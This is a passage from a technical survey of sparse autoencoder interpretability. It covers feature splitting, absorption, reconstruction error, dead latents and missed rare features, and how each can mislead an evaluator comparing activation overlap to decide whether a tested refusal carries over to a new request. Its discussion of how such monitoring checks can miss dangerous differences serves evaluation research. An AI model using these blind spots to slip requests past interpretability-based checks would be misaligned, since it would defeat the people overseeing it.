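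Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. Their result means that an overlap score between two inputs always depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides the activations.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these directions, starting with the most common. Broad features that disappear through splitting should then return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.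 About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a similarity cutoff of 0.7.

They also found broad features that disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" was active on text with four more specific prefixes.

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
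| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the broad latent. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed as many active latents per text in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 dictionaries with only about 35 to 44 active latents per token at every size, and Peng and colleagues would expect splitting in large dictionaries when so few latents can be active. But Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream of a chat model, which an evaluator would usually compare. Even in their experiments, about 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary.

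### Feature absorption

The narrower latents produced by ordinary splitting are usually easy to recognize. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent still seems to work but doesn't activate on some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and studied it using a task with clear right answers, identifying the first letter of a word.

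"A is for Absorption" examines Gemma 2 2B's activations at a word when the prompt asks for that word's first letter. One sparse autoencoder for layer 3 had a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words. It was inactive on "short", although the model could still tell that the word starts with S. A different latent, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead.

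Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the "short" latent also carried the information about the first letter. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates words starting with S from other words. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly on this word as the main latent typically did on others, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After they took the component along the probe's direction out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

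Someone who read only the latents' labels would conclude that the model had failed to represent the first letter of "short". The same mistake could matter for safety. For example, a dictionary might have a general latent for weapons and a specific one for nerve agents. If the specific latent has absorbed the general one, a request about nerve agents would not activate the "weapons" latent, even if the model represents nerve agents as weapons.

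### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let $f_1$ be a general feature, such as "starts with S", and $f_2$ a specific one, such as "short". The two are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Two latents represent them, with encoder directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ and decoder directions $w_1$ and $w_2$:

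$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad w_1 = f_1, \qquad w_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

The number $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. At 0, each latent represents its own feature. At 1, the specific latent has fully absorbed the general feature.

If only the general feature is present, the input is $f_1$. The first latent has an activation of 1 and the second an activation of 0, so the reconstruction is $f_1$. If both features are present, the input is $f_1 + f_2$. The first latent then has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the second an activation of 1, which gives

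$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, whatever the value of $\delta$. But the sparsity cost changes. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability that only the general feature is present and $p_{11}$ the probability that both are. With a penalty on the sum of the activations, the expected cost is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

The sparsity penalty falls as the degree of absorption, $\delta$, rises, so training favors full absorption, where the general latent does not activate when the specific feature is present. If the general feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the specific feature on 5%, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

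The proof covers only this family of weights, and it allows the direction $w_2$ to be longer than 1. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the second latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to give the same reconstruction. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less. When both features are present, full absorption lowers it from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1. If the penalty instead counts active latents, only full absorption lowers it, from 2 to 1.

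Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution.

The general latent can weaken even if the relation between the features is not strict. In another run, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent's activation was 1.00 when its feature was alone and 0.67 when both were present. In a third run, the strength of the general feature varied. The general latent's activation was only 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and the latent was inactive when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this weakening partial absorption. It leaves a latent so weak that a slightly higher cutoff would remove it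 from the active set.

### Measuring absorption and trying to prevent it

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe identified the first letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter were active. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and its direction was slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents or fewer active latents per token.

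This measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also does not work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has moved the information about the first letter to the end of the prompt, so removing latents at the word's position has little effect.

The version of the absorption measure in SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, covers all layers, partial absorption and absorption by several latents. They compared seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores but were slightly worse on standard measures, such as reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity.

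A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest might contain the first 1,000 latents, the next the first 4,000, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the loss is a weighted sum over the $K$ nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_k \lVert f^{(k)}(x) \rVert_1 \right)$$

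Here $f^{(k)}$ contains the activations in the $k$th dictionary, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is that dictionary's reconstruction. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent appears only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" latent did not activate on the word "short", the smallest dictionary could not reconstruct that part of the activation, and its error would rise. This discourages absorption when the general and specific latents first appear in dictionaries of different sizes, but training still favors absorption when both first appear in the same dictionary.

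### How absorption changes the score

Suppose two inputs contain the same four concepts, and the second also contains a more specific version of the fourth. In a small dictionary with one latent for each of the four concepts, both inputs activate the same four latents, so the overlap is 4/4, or 1. A larger dictionary also has a fifth latent for the specific concept, which has absorbed the fourth latent and activates in its place. The first input now activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second activates 1, 2, 3 and 5. They share three of five latents, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.60.

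Absorption causes only half of this drop. If the larger dictionary had the specific latent but no absorption, the second input would activate all five latents, and the overlap would be 4/5, or 0.80. That lower score would be fair because the second input does have an additional property. Absorption lowers the score further by making the inputs look as if they also differ in a concept they share.

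Matching latents by decoder direction may not correct this. In the proof, a fully absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general one, which is high enough to notice. But the real "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", because most of its direction represented other things about the word.

### When a broad latent hides a difference

Different content can also activate the same latents, and this error is more dangerous for an evaluator who hopes to reuse a test result. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for dangerous chemicals. A tested request about mixing bleach and ammonia and a new request about making a nerve agent might activate the same latents, with an overlap of 1. A larger dictionary might have separate latents for household chemicals and chemical weapons, which would reveal the difference. If that difference causes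 the model to refuse one request and not the other, an evaluator using the small dictionary could wrongly conclude that the test result applies to the new request.

Peng and colleagues found a latent of this kind in a dictionary with 4,096 latents. It was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Their largest dictionary had separate latents for these subjects. In the small dictionary, a question about fictional robots and a description of an electrical device could therefore appear to share a concept when they mostly just share the word "transformer".

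A small dictionary can also miss a concept altogether, as with "make sure" in GPT-2. If two inputs differ only in that concept, they may activate exactly the same latents. An evaluator may investigate when overlap is low, but can't tell from a high score that the dictionary was too coarse.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues tested whether adding content to an input changes the set of active latents in a sensible way. If each latent represented one concept, "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

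They first tried this on artificial activations made by adding known feature directions, each present 20% of the time. After training ReLU SAEs on these activations, they compared the active set for two features together with the union of the active sets for each feature alone. The Jaccard overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions, dictionaries that were far too small did badly, but sufficiently large ones did well, sometimes even with fewer latents than features. Active sets can therefore combine as expected in principle. But the artificial features occurred independently of each other, so this test left out the dependence between features that causes absorption.

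Real models gave much worse results. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of phrases that start with a noun and add up to five compatible adjectives, and put each phrase into the sentence "This is a ...". They then compared the active sets at the noun. The share of the noun's original latents that disappeared was

$$R = \frac{|A(\text{noun}) \setminus A(\text{noun with adjectives})|}{|A(\text{noun})|}$$

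Adding adjectives to a noun typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of the latents that the noun activated on its own. If the noun activates the same number of latents with and without adjectives, losing 20% of the original latents gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.67, and losing 60% gives 0.25. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and going from one adjective to five raised the share lost by roughly 20 percentage points. Losses also tended to be larger in later layers, where a single adjective deactivated about 50% of the latents. The pattern was similar in five sizes of Gemma 3 and in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

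Some of this may come from the model rather than the SAE. A model does not have to process a yellow shovel as a shovel with one property added, and later layers may need different information about it. To look for signs of this, Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the activations of earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at some earlier layer. The model may therefore have represented the information and then stopped carrying it in the same form. But an SAE trained on one layer is not fully reliable when applied to another.

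They also examined the encoder's values for the lost latents. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had values at the noun between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, where $\theta$ is the latent's threshold, and few had clearly negative values. The other Gemma models and Llama were broadly similar, but in Mistral almost all values were clearly negative, and GPT-2 had no clear pattern. Bolik and colleagues call the range from $-\theta$ to $\theta$ "near zero". It includes values of exactly zero as well as values just under the threshold, so the result does not show that 80% of these latents almost activated.

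One possible cause is interference between latent directions, where adding a concept pushes an unrelated latent's value below its threshold. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding randomly chosen latent directions to a noun's activations. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this switched off a share of latents comparable to the real losses, but the effect did not grow with depth as the real losses did. They conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but does not fully explain them.

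Absorption is another possible cause, since "yellow shovel" could activate a specific latent that replaces a general one. If it were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should lose fewer latents, but the Gemma 3 dictionaries, which were Matryoshka SAEs, lost about as many as the others. This is weak evidence, because the other dictionaries belonged to different models. It doesn't contradict SAEBench, which compared the designs on the same model and found that Matryoshka SAEs had better absorption scores. But it suggests that an evaluator should not expect a Matryoshka SAE to keep active sets stable.

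### Overlap and human judgments of similarity

When Bolik and colleagues compared active sets and the cosine similarity of activations with human word categories, neither method agreed closely with the categories, and which did better depended on the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance, active sets scored 0.30 at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 at the best layer of GPT-2, compared with 0.43 and 0.30 for cosine similarity. Active sets did slightly better in some of the larger Gemma models, scoring 0.44 against 0.40 in the 27B model.

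Overlap poorly predicted human typicality ratings in all the models. Its correlation with cosine similarity at the same layer was consistently positive but well below 1, so it only partly reflects the model's own similarity structure. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the meaning of two inputs how high their overlap should be, and the overlap measured between paraphrases is a better guide to what to expect.

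### Rare latents near the TopK cutoff

In TopK SAEs, rare latents close to the cutoff often become inactive when a sentence is paraphrased. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. Other latents may overtake the latent and push it out of the top $k$, or it may stay in the top $k$ while its score falls to zero or below, in which case the SAE sets it to zero. With $k = 128$, one latent ranked 128th on a sentence about the band BIGBANG but 155th on a close paraphrase, so it became inactive.

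In other layers and SAE designs too, an active latent's distance from the cutoff helps predict whether it will drop out. Huang and colleagues ranked active latents by this distance and measured how well the ranking predicted which would drop out, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUROC was 0.73 at layer 8 of GPT-2 and between 0.75 and 0.85 at six other layers. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 61.8% of the latents closest to their thresholds became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above.

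As a remedy, Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss. For a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$, let $a_i(x')$ be latent $i$'s score on the paraphrase, and let $B(x')$ be a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff. The extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)} \big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big]_+$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of latents active on the original text and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative values to zero. The term penalizes the SAE whenever a latent from the original text fails to beat its closest competitors on the paraphrase by at least $\gamma$.

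On new texts, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. A cruder approach, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, lowered the share on the texts used to compare methods and roughly quadrupled the error. The first approach raised the share from 92.9% to 94.6% in a Qwen model but lowered it slightly in Gemma 2 9B, from 64.7% to 63.9%.

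A more serious limitation for comparing inputs is that, in GPT-2, the remedy also made rare latents more likely to stay active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. The share that stayed active rose from 69.0% to 75.5% for true paraphrases and from 45.2% to 50.7% for mismatched ones, so the gap grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 percentage points. Overlap scores would be higher with the new SAE, but they would be little better at separating texts with the same meaning from texts with different meanings.

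These figures may not apply to comparisons at a single token, because Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations over all its tokens before passing them to the SAE.

Having few active latents per token encourages splitting and absorption, but in a TopK SAE, having many makes rare latents less stable. An evaluator therefore can't choose a setting that avoids both problems.

### Checking whether a difference is real

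An evaluator can repeat the comparison with a small, a medium and a large dictionary for the same layer, measuring the floor and ceiling separately for each. If overlap is high relative to these in the small dictionary but low in the large one, the large dictionary may have split shared concepts, or the small one may have hidden a real difference. The overlap score can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to look at the latents that differ. If one request activates a latent for "weapon" in formal English and the other activates a latent for "weapon" in slang, the difference may not matter, but it probably does if the latents are for kitchen knives and explosives.

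**Grouping related latents.** Leask and colleagues link latents in a large dictionary to those in a smaller one if their directions are similar enough. An evaluator can treat each linked family as one unit, which is active if any of its members is. In the example where splitting lowered the overlap from 0.67 to 0.33, grouping the three split pairs would raise it back to 0.67. However, grouping brings back the broad latent's weakness. If the members of a family have different effects on the model's response, the evaluator should keep them separate.

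Absorption needs a different kind of grouping, because an absorbing latent may be only slightly similar to the general one. If the evaluator has a probe with direction $v$ for the general concept, the active latents' total contribution to that concept is

$$c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w_i \cdot v)$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. For the word "short", the weak alignment of 0.12 and the fivefold activation give about the same contribution as the main latent gives on other words. The sum therefore stays roughly constant when the active latents change. But training the probe requires labeled examples of the concept, and an evaluator who has them can also apply the probe directly to the model's activations, without an SAE.

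**Inspecting values just below the threshold.** If a latent is active on only one input, the evaluator can check how close it came to activating on the other input by looking at its value before the SAE sets it to zero. The evaluator compares this value with the latent's own threshold in a JumpReLU SAE, or with the lowest value that made the top $k$ in a TopK SAE. Suppose two inputs activate 20 latents each and share 12, an overlap of 12/28, or 0.43. If 10 of the 16 unshared latents narrowly missed the cutoff on the other input, counting them as shared raises the overlap to 22/28, or 0.79. Reporting both numbers shows how much of the difference depends on the cutoff. The evaluator has to apply the same rule to unrelated inputs, since counting near misses will raise their overlap too.

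## Checking what the dictionary leaves out

Grouping latents and inspecting near misses can correct for differences that the dictionary exaggerates, but neither can reveal a difference that no latent captures. An SAE reconstructs only part of each activation. The rest, the reconstruction error $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, is not represented in the set of active latents, but the language model's later layers still receive it. This omission matters most when overlap is high, because an evaluator might then skip new tests.

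Suppose a new input and a tested input have activations $x$ and $t$ of length 1, and both activate the same latents at the same strengths. Their shared reconstruction holds 80% of the squared length of each activation, and the errors are at right angles to it. Each error then has a squared length of 0.2, and the cosine similarity between the two activations is

$$x \cdot t = \hat{x}\cdot\hat{t} + e(x)\cdot e(t) = 0.8 + e(x)\cdot e(t)$$

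The similarity is 1 if the errors are identical, 0.8 if they are unrelated and 0.6 if they are opposite. The Jaccard overlap, coverage, the weighted Jaccard overlap and the decoder score are 1 in all three cases, because they depend only on the latents.

### Measuring the error

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

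Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. Many papers report the explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

A single direction can make the FVU look far too good. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates the direction in which activations vary most, the first principal component, from all the others. If that component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU of everything else is about

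$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w_1}$$

For example, if $w_1$ is 95%, a reported FVU of 1% means the SAE misses 20% of the remaining variance. The paper's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The effect is much milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the FVU outside the first component is about 2.1 times the total FVU. The first component comes from a few extremely large values that can be nearly the same for every input, so the content that distinguishes two inputs may lie mostly in the other components. An evaluator should therefore remove the first component before computing the FVU or comparing the original activations by cosine similarity.

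An average over tokens can also hide failures. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained a dictionary for Qwen3-8B that explained 77% of the variance overall. But on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. Errors that large should have ruined the overall figure too, so the two figures may have been averaged differently. An evaluator needs the error on the inputs being compared, not just the average published with the dictionary.

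A second measure is the effect of the error on the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record the increase in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Many papers convert this increase into a share of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\hat{x}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{x}}$$

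$L_x$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\hat{x}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when the activation is removed. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.1 and 12.0. The share recovered is 99%, but only because removing the activation raises the loss so much. With the reconstruction, the loss is still 0.1 higher than normal, so the correct token typically gets about 10% less probability.

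On this kind of measure, Naihin and Stambler's dictionaries scored above 0.99 while leaving 23% of the variance unexplained. But *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that replacing activations with reconstructions can degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%. The two measures can also rank dictionaries differently. The SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less variance than ordinary ones but recovered more of the loss when they replaced activations at several layers at once.

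### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE error has a lot of structure. This matters to an evaluator, who could mostly ignore the error if it were random noise. They studied 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A similar method typically explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the errors' squared length. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that the figure for error vectors is an average over coordinates, so it does not show that most of every error is predictable.

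Engels and colleagues split each error into the part that the linear map predicts and the rest, which they call the nonlinear part. They argue that the linear part contains features the dictionary has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them. They then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left a larger fraction of the variance unexplained (0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part), and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret.

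A larger dictionary may reveal a difference that lies in the linear part of the error, but it could still miss one in the nonlinear part. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents per token was fixed. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. Improving the encoder by choosing the active latents with a more careful search lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

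### Whether the error affects behavior

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error both affect the model's output. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, and each reduced the next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size. They cite an earlier finding that replacing activations with reconstructions increases the loss more than random changes of the same size do. Later studies found that this gap disappears if the comparison uses changes in the direction from one real activation to another instead of random changes. This suggests that the error matters about as much to the model as ordinary differences between activations.

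Studies of particular tasks provide similar evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study that traced how latents produce a model's answers. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), an image anomaly detector's AUROC was 0.872 with its original activations and 0.837 with SAE reconstructions.

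A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the latents explain the model's behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measured how well the combined effects of latents explain three simple behaviors, including subject-verb agreement, using six SAEs at the same point in Gemma 3 1B. A prompt's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was almost unrelated to mistakes about the direction of an effect, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01.

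An evaluator can test the error directly by replacing the new input's error with the tested input's. The new input keeps its own reconstruction, so its activation becomes $\hat{x} + e(t)$. If the scores for refusing and answering barely change, the difference between the errors probably doesn't matter at that layer and position. If they change a lot, a high overlap between the active sets is misleading. The replacement can create an activation that the model would never produce by itself, so the evaluator should repeat the test with pairs of tested inputs to see how much change is normal.

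### Typos and the energy score

*At the Edge of Understanding*, a 2026 ICML paper, examined how unfamiliar text affects both the active set and the error. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. They trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same stories.

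The researchers added typos by swapping neighboring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitalization. With a typo in every word, a story activated nearly 30% more latents at layer 6 than the clean version. If a clean story activates 100 latents and the version with typos activates the same 100 plus 30 others, the Jaccard overlap is 100/130, or 0.77.

The study found a similar increase in active latents in Llama 3.1 8B, along with worse performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words in each question, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The effect was weaker on a version of the test that excludes questions the model may have seen in training, where typos in 75% of words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and activated about 10% more latents. The additional latents and the lower accuracy occurred together,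 but this does not show that one caused the other.

The study combines the reconstruction error and the unusual latents in an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term divides the squared error by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data. The second multiplies each latent's activation by a weight that depends on $p_i$, the share of training examples on which the latent is active. The weight is about 6.9 for a latent active on 0.1% of examples, 2.2 for one active on 10%, and zero for one active on half. Latents active on more than half of the examples lower the score. A latent that was never active on the training examples would have an infinite weight, so $p_i$ needs a lower limit.

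The mean energy in the small model was 527.9 on clean stories, 568.7 when half the words had typos, and 600.4 on Shakespeare. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing clean text from text with typos using the score. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction.

| Words with typos | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
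|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The energy score performs modestly better than Mahalanobis distance, which does not require an SAE. The task was also fairly easy. When the researchers used only the number of additional latents to distinguish successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks in Llama, they were right 67.8% of the time.

Unlike an overlap score, the energy score rises when the SAE reconstructs an input badly, even if the input activates only latents that were active in testing, and it gives more weight to rare latents. But it compares the new input with the dictionary's training data rather than with the tested inputs, so a low score means that the input is ordinary, even if nobody has tested the model on anything like it. An evaluator should therefore check whether the new input's energy is within the range for the tested inputs, and report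 the reconstruction and rarity terms separately, since the total does not show which of them increased.

The energy score also can't detect the difference in the example with two activations of length 1. Their latents are the same and their errors are equally long, so their energy is the same even if the errors point in opposite directions. Detecting the difference requires comparing the error vectors themselves. The study is also limited to SAEs with an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents, so any effect would have to appear in the error or in which latents are active.

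### Dead latents

A dictionary can also miss content because many of its latents are dead. Counts of dead latents depend on how much text researchers check. Li counted a latent as dead if it was not selected for any of the last 10 million activations, and found at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at the recorded points in training. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used windows of 10 to 50 million tokens and warns that counting over a single batch often marks rarely active latents as dead. A latent that did not activate on a reference set may still activate on a new input, which would be useful evidence that the input is unusual.

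Dead latents are often a minor problem in current public dictionaries for language models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, reports a negligible number in almost all of its dictionaries, which have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents each. But the share of dead latents varies greatly with training. Naihin and Stambler's standard dictionary for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B had none after training on 500 million tokens. In another of their comparisons, 77.4% of latents were dead, and tripling the size of the dictionary raised this to 89.4%.

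*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applied SAEs to medical search, found that allowing fewer latents to be active at once left more of the dictionary dead. In a dictionary of 9,216 latents, 29.4% were dead when 64 could be active, compared with 4.1% when 256 could. With the limit at 64, adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error lowered the dead share to 0.4%.

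Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why some models have so many more dead latents than others. With the same settings, almost no latents were dead in SAEs for GPT-2, but 72% were in SAEs for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Let $\mu$ be the average activation and $w_i$ the encoder direction of latent $i$. At the start of training, the latent's value before the nonlinearity is

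$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Only the second term depends on the input. If the average is large compared with the variation around it, the first term almost entirely determines which latents activate. Latents that point away from the average never activate, and those that point strongly toward it always do, which raises the overlap between any two inputs. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the expected share of latents whose value is never positive is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the length of the average to the size of the variation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 0.001% when $\gamma$ is 1 and 39% when $\gamma$ is 15, which is roughly the value of $\gamma$ for AlphaFold3. In a TopK SAE, many more latents are dead because they never reach the top $k$. Subtracting the average from every activation before training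 lowered the initial share of dead latents in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

### Rare features without a latent

Even a dictionary with no dead latents may have no latent for a rare feature. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and is present on a share $p$ of tokens. Giving it its own latent can lower the average squared error by at most about $p\,a^2$. The possible reduction in training error is therefore 10,000 times smaller for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens than for an equally strong one that occurs once in a hundred. The rarer feature also provides far fewer examples to learn from, about 500 in a training run of 500 million tokens.

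In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. The most common features were present on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million, with an average of 20 present at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

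Even when all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE found a close match for only three out of 3,200, though it explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them. These percentages don't apply directly to real activations, which may be easier or harder to decompose than random directions.

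Missing features are a serious problem for safety evaluations, because even a rare feature, such as one for a particular precursor of a nerve agent, can determine the response. An evaluator who knows which distinction matters can train a linear classifier on the error vectors of labeled examples. If the classifier can tell the dangerous chemical from harmless ones on new examples, the error contains information that the evaluator should not ignore. But this test can't check for distinctions that nobody has thought of.

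### A dictionary with 50 live latents

When most of a dictionary is dead, overlap can be high simply because few latents are left to activate. Wu and Zhu (2026) provide an extreme example in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*. They studied a system in which two vision-language models exchange vectors instead of written messages. They trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents on these vectors and recorded which latents were active on nine sets of test questions, in subjects including mathematics, medicine and programming.

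Only 50 of the 4,096 latents were ever active. The sets of active latents for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.906, and no pair was below 0.878. These scores don't necessarily show that the models communicate in much the same way about mathematics and medicine, because each task may activate nearly all of the 50 latents. If each task activates 47 of them, for example, any two tasks must share at least 44, which gives an overlap of at least 0.88 whatever the latents represent. Wu and Zhu warn that saturation may have inflated the scores.

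The table shows the overlap expected by chance if all live latents are equally common. The SAE allowed 16 active latents per token. The figure of 47 per task is an assumption that fits the reported overlap.

| Live latents | Two tokens with 16 active latents each | Two tasks with 47 active latents each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The reconstruction error did not reveal this. It was less than 1% of the original vectors' length, and average accuracy on seven of the tasks fell only from 49.9% to 49.0% when the receiving model used the reconstructions. However, Wu and Zhu compared the error with the vectors' total length, not with how much the vectors vary between messages. If most of each vector is the same in every message, a dictionary can reconstruct it almost perfectly while capturing little of what distinguishes one message from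 another. Wu and Zhu also say that the small number of live latents could reflect either simple messages or a failure in training. Under either explanation, an evaluator should report how many latents are active at least once on a large and varied reference set, and correct the overlap for chance.

### Inputs unlike the dictionary's training data

An SAE may lack latents for content that was rare in its training text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several public collections of SAEs. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, a public dataset of general text, while Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope used their developers' own data. The paper's SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models used FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. None of these datasets focuses on harmful requests in Tajik, so the SAEs may lack latents for such requests.

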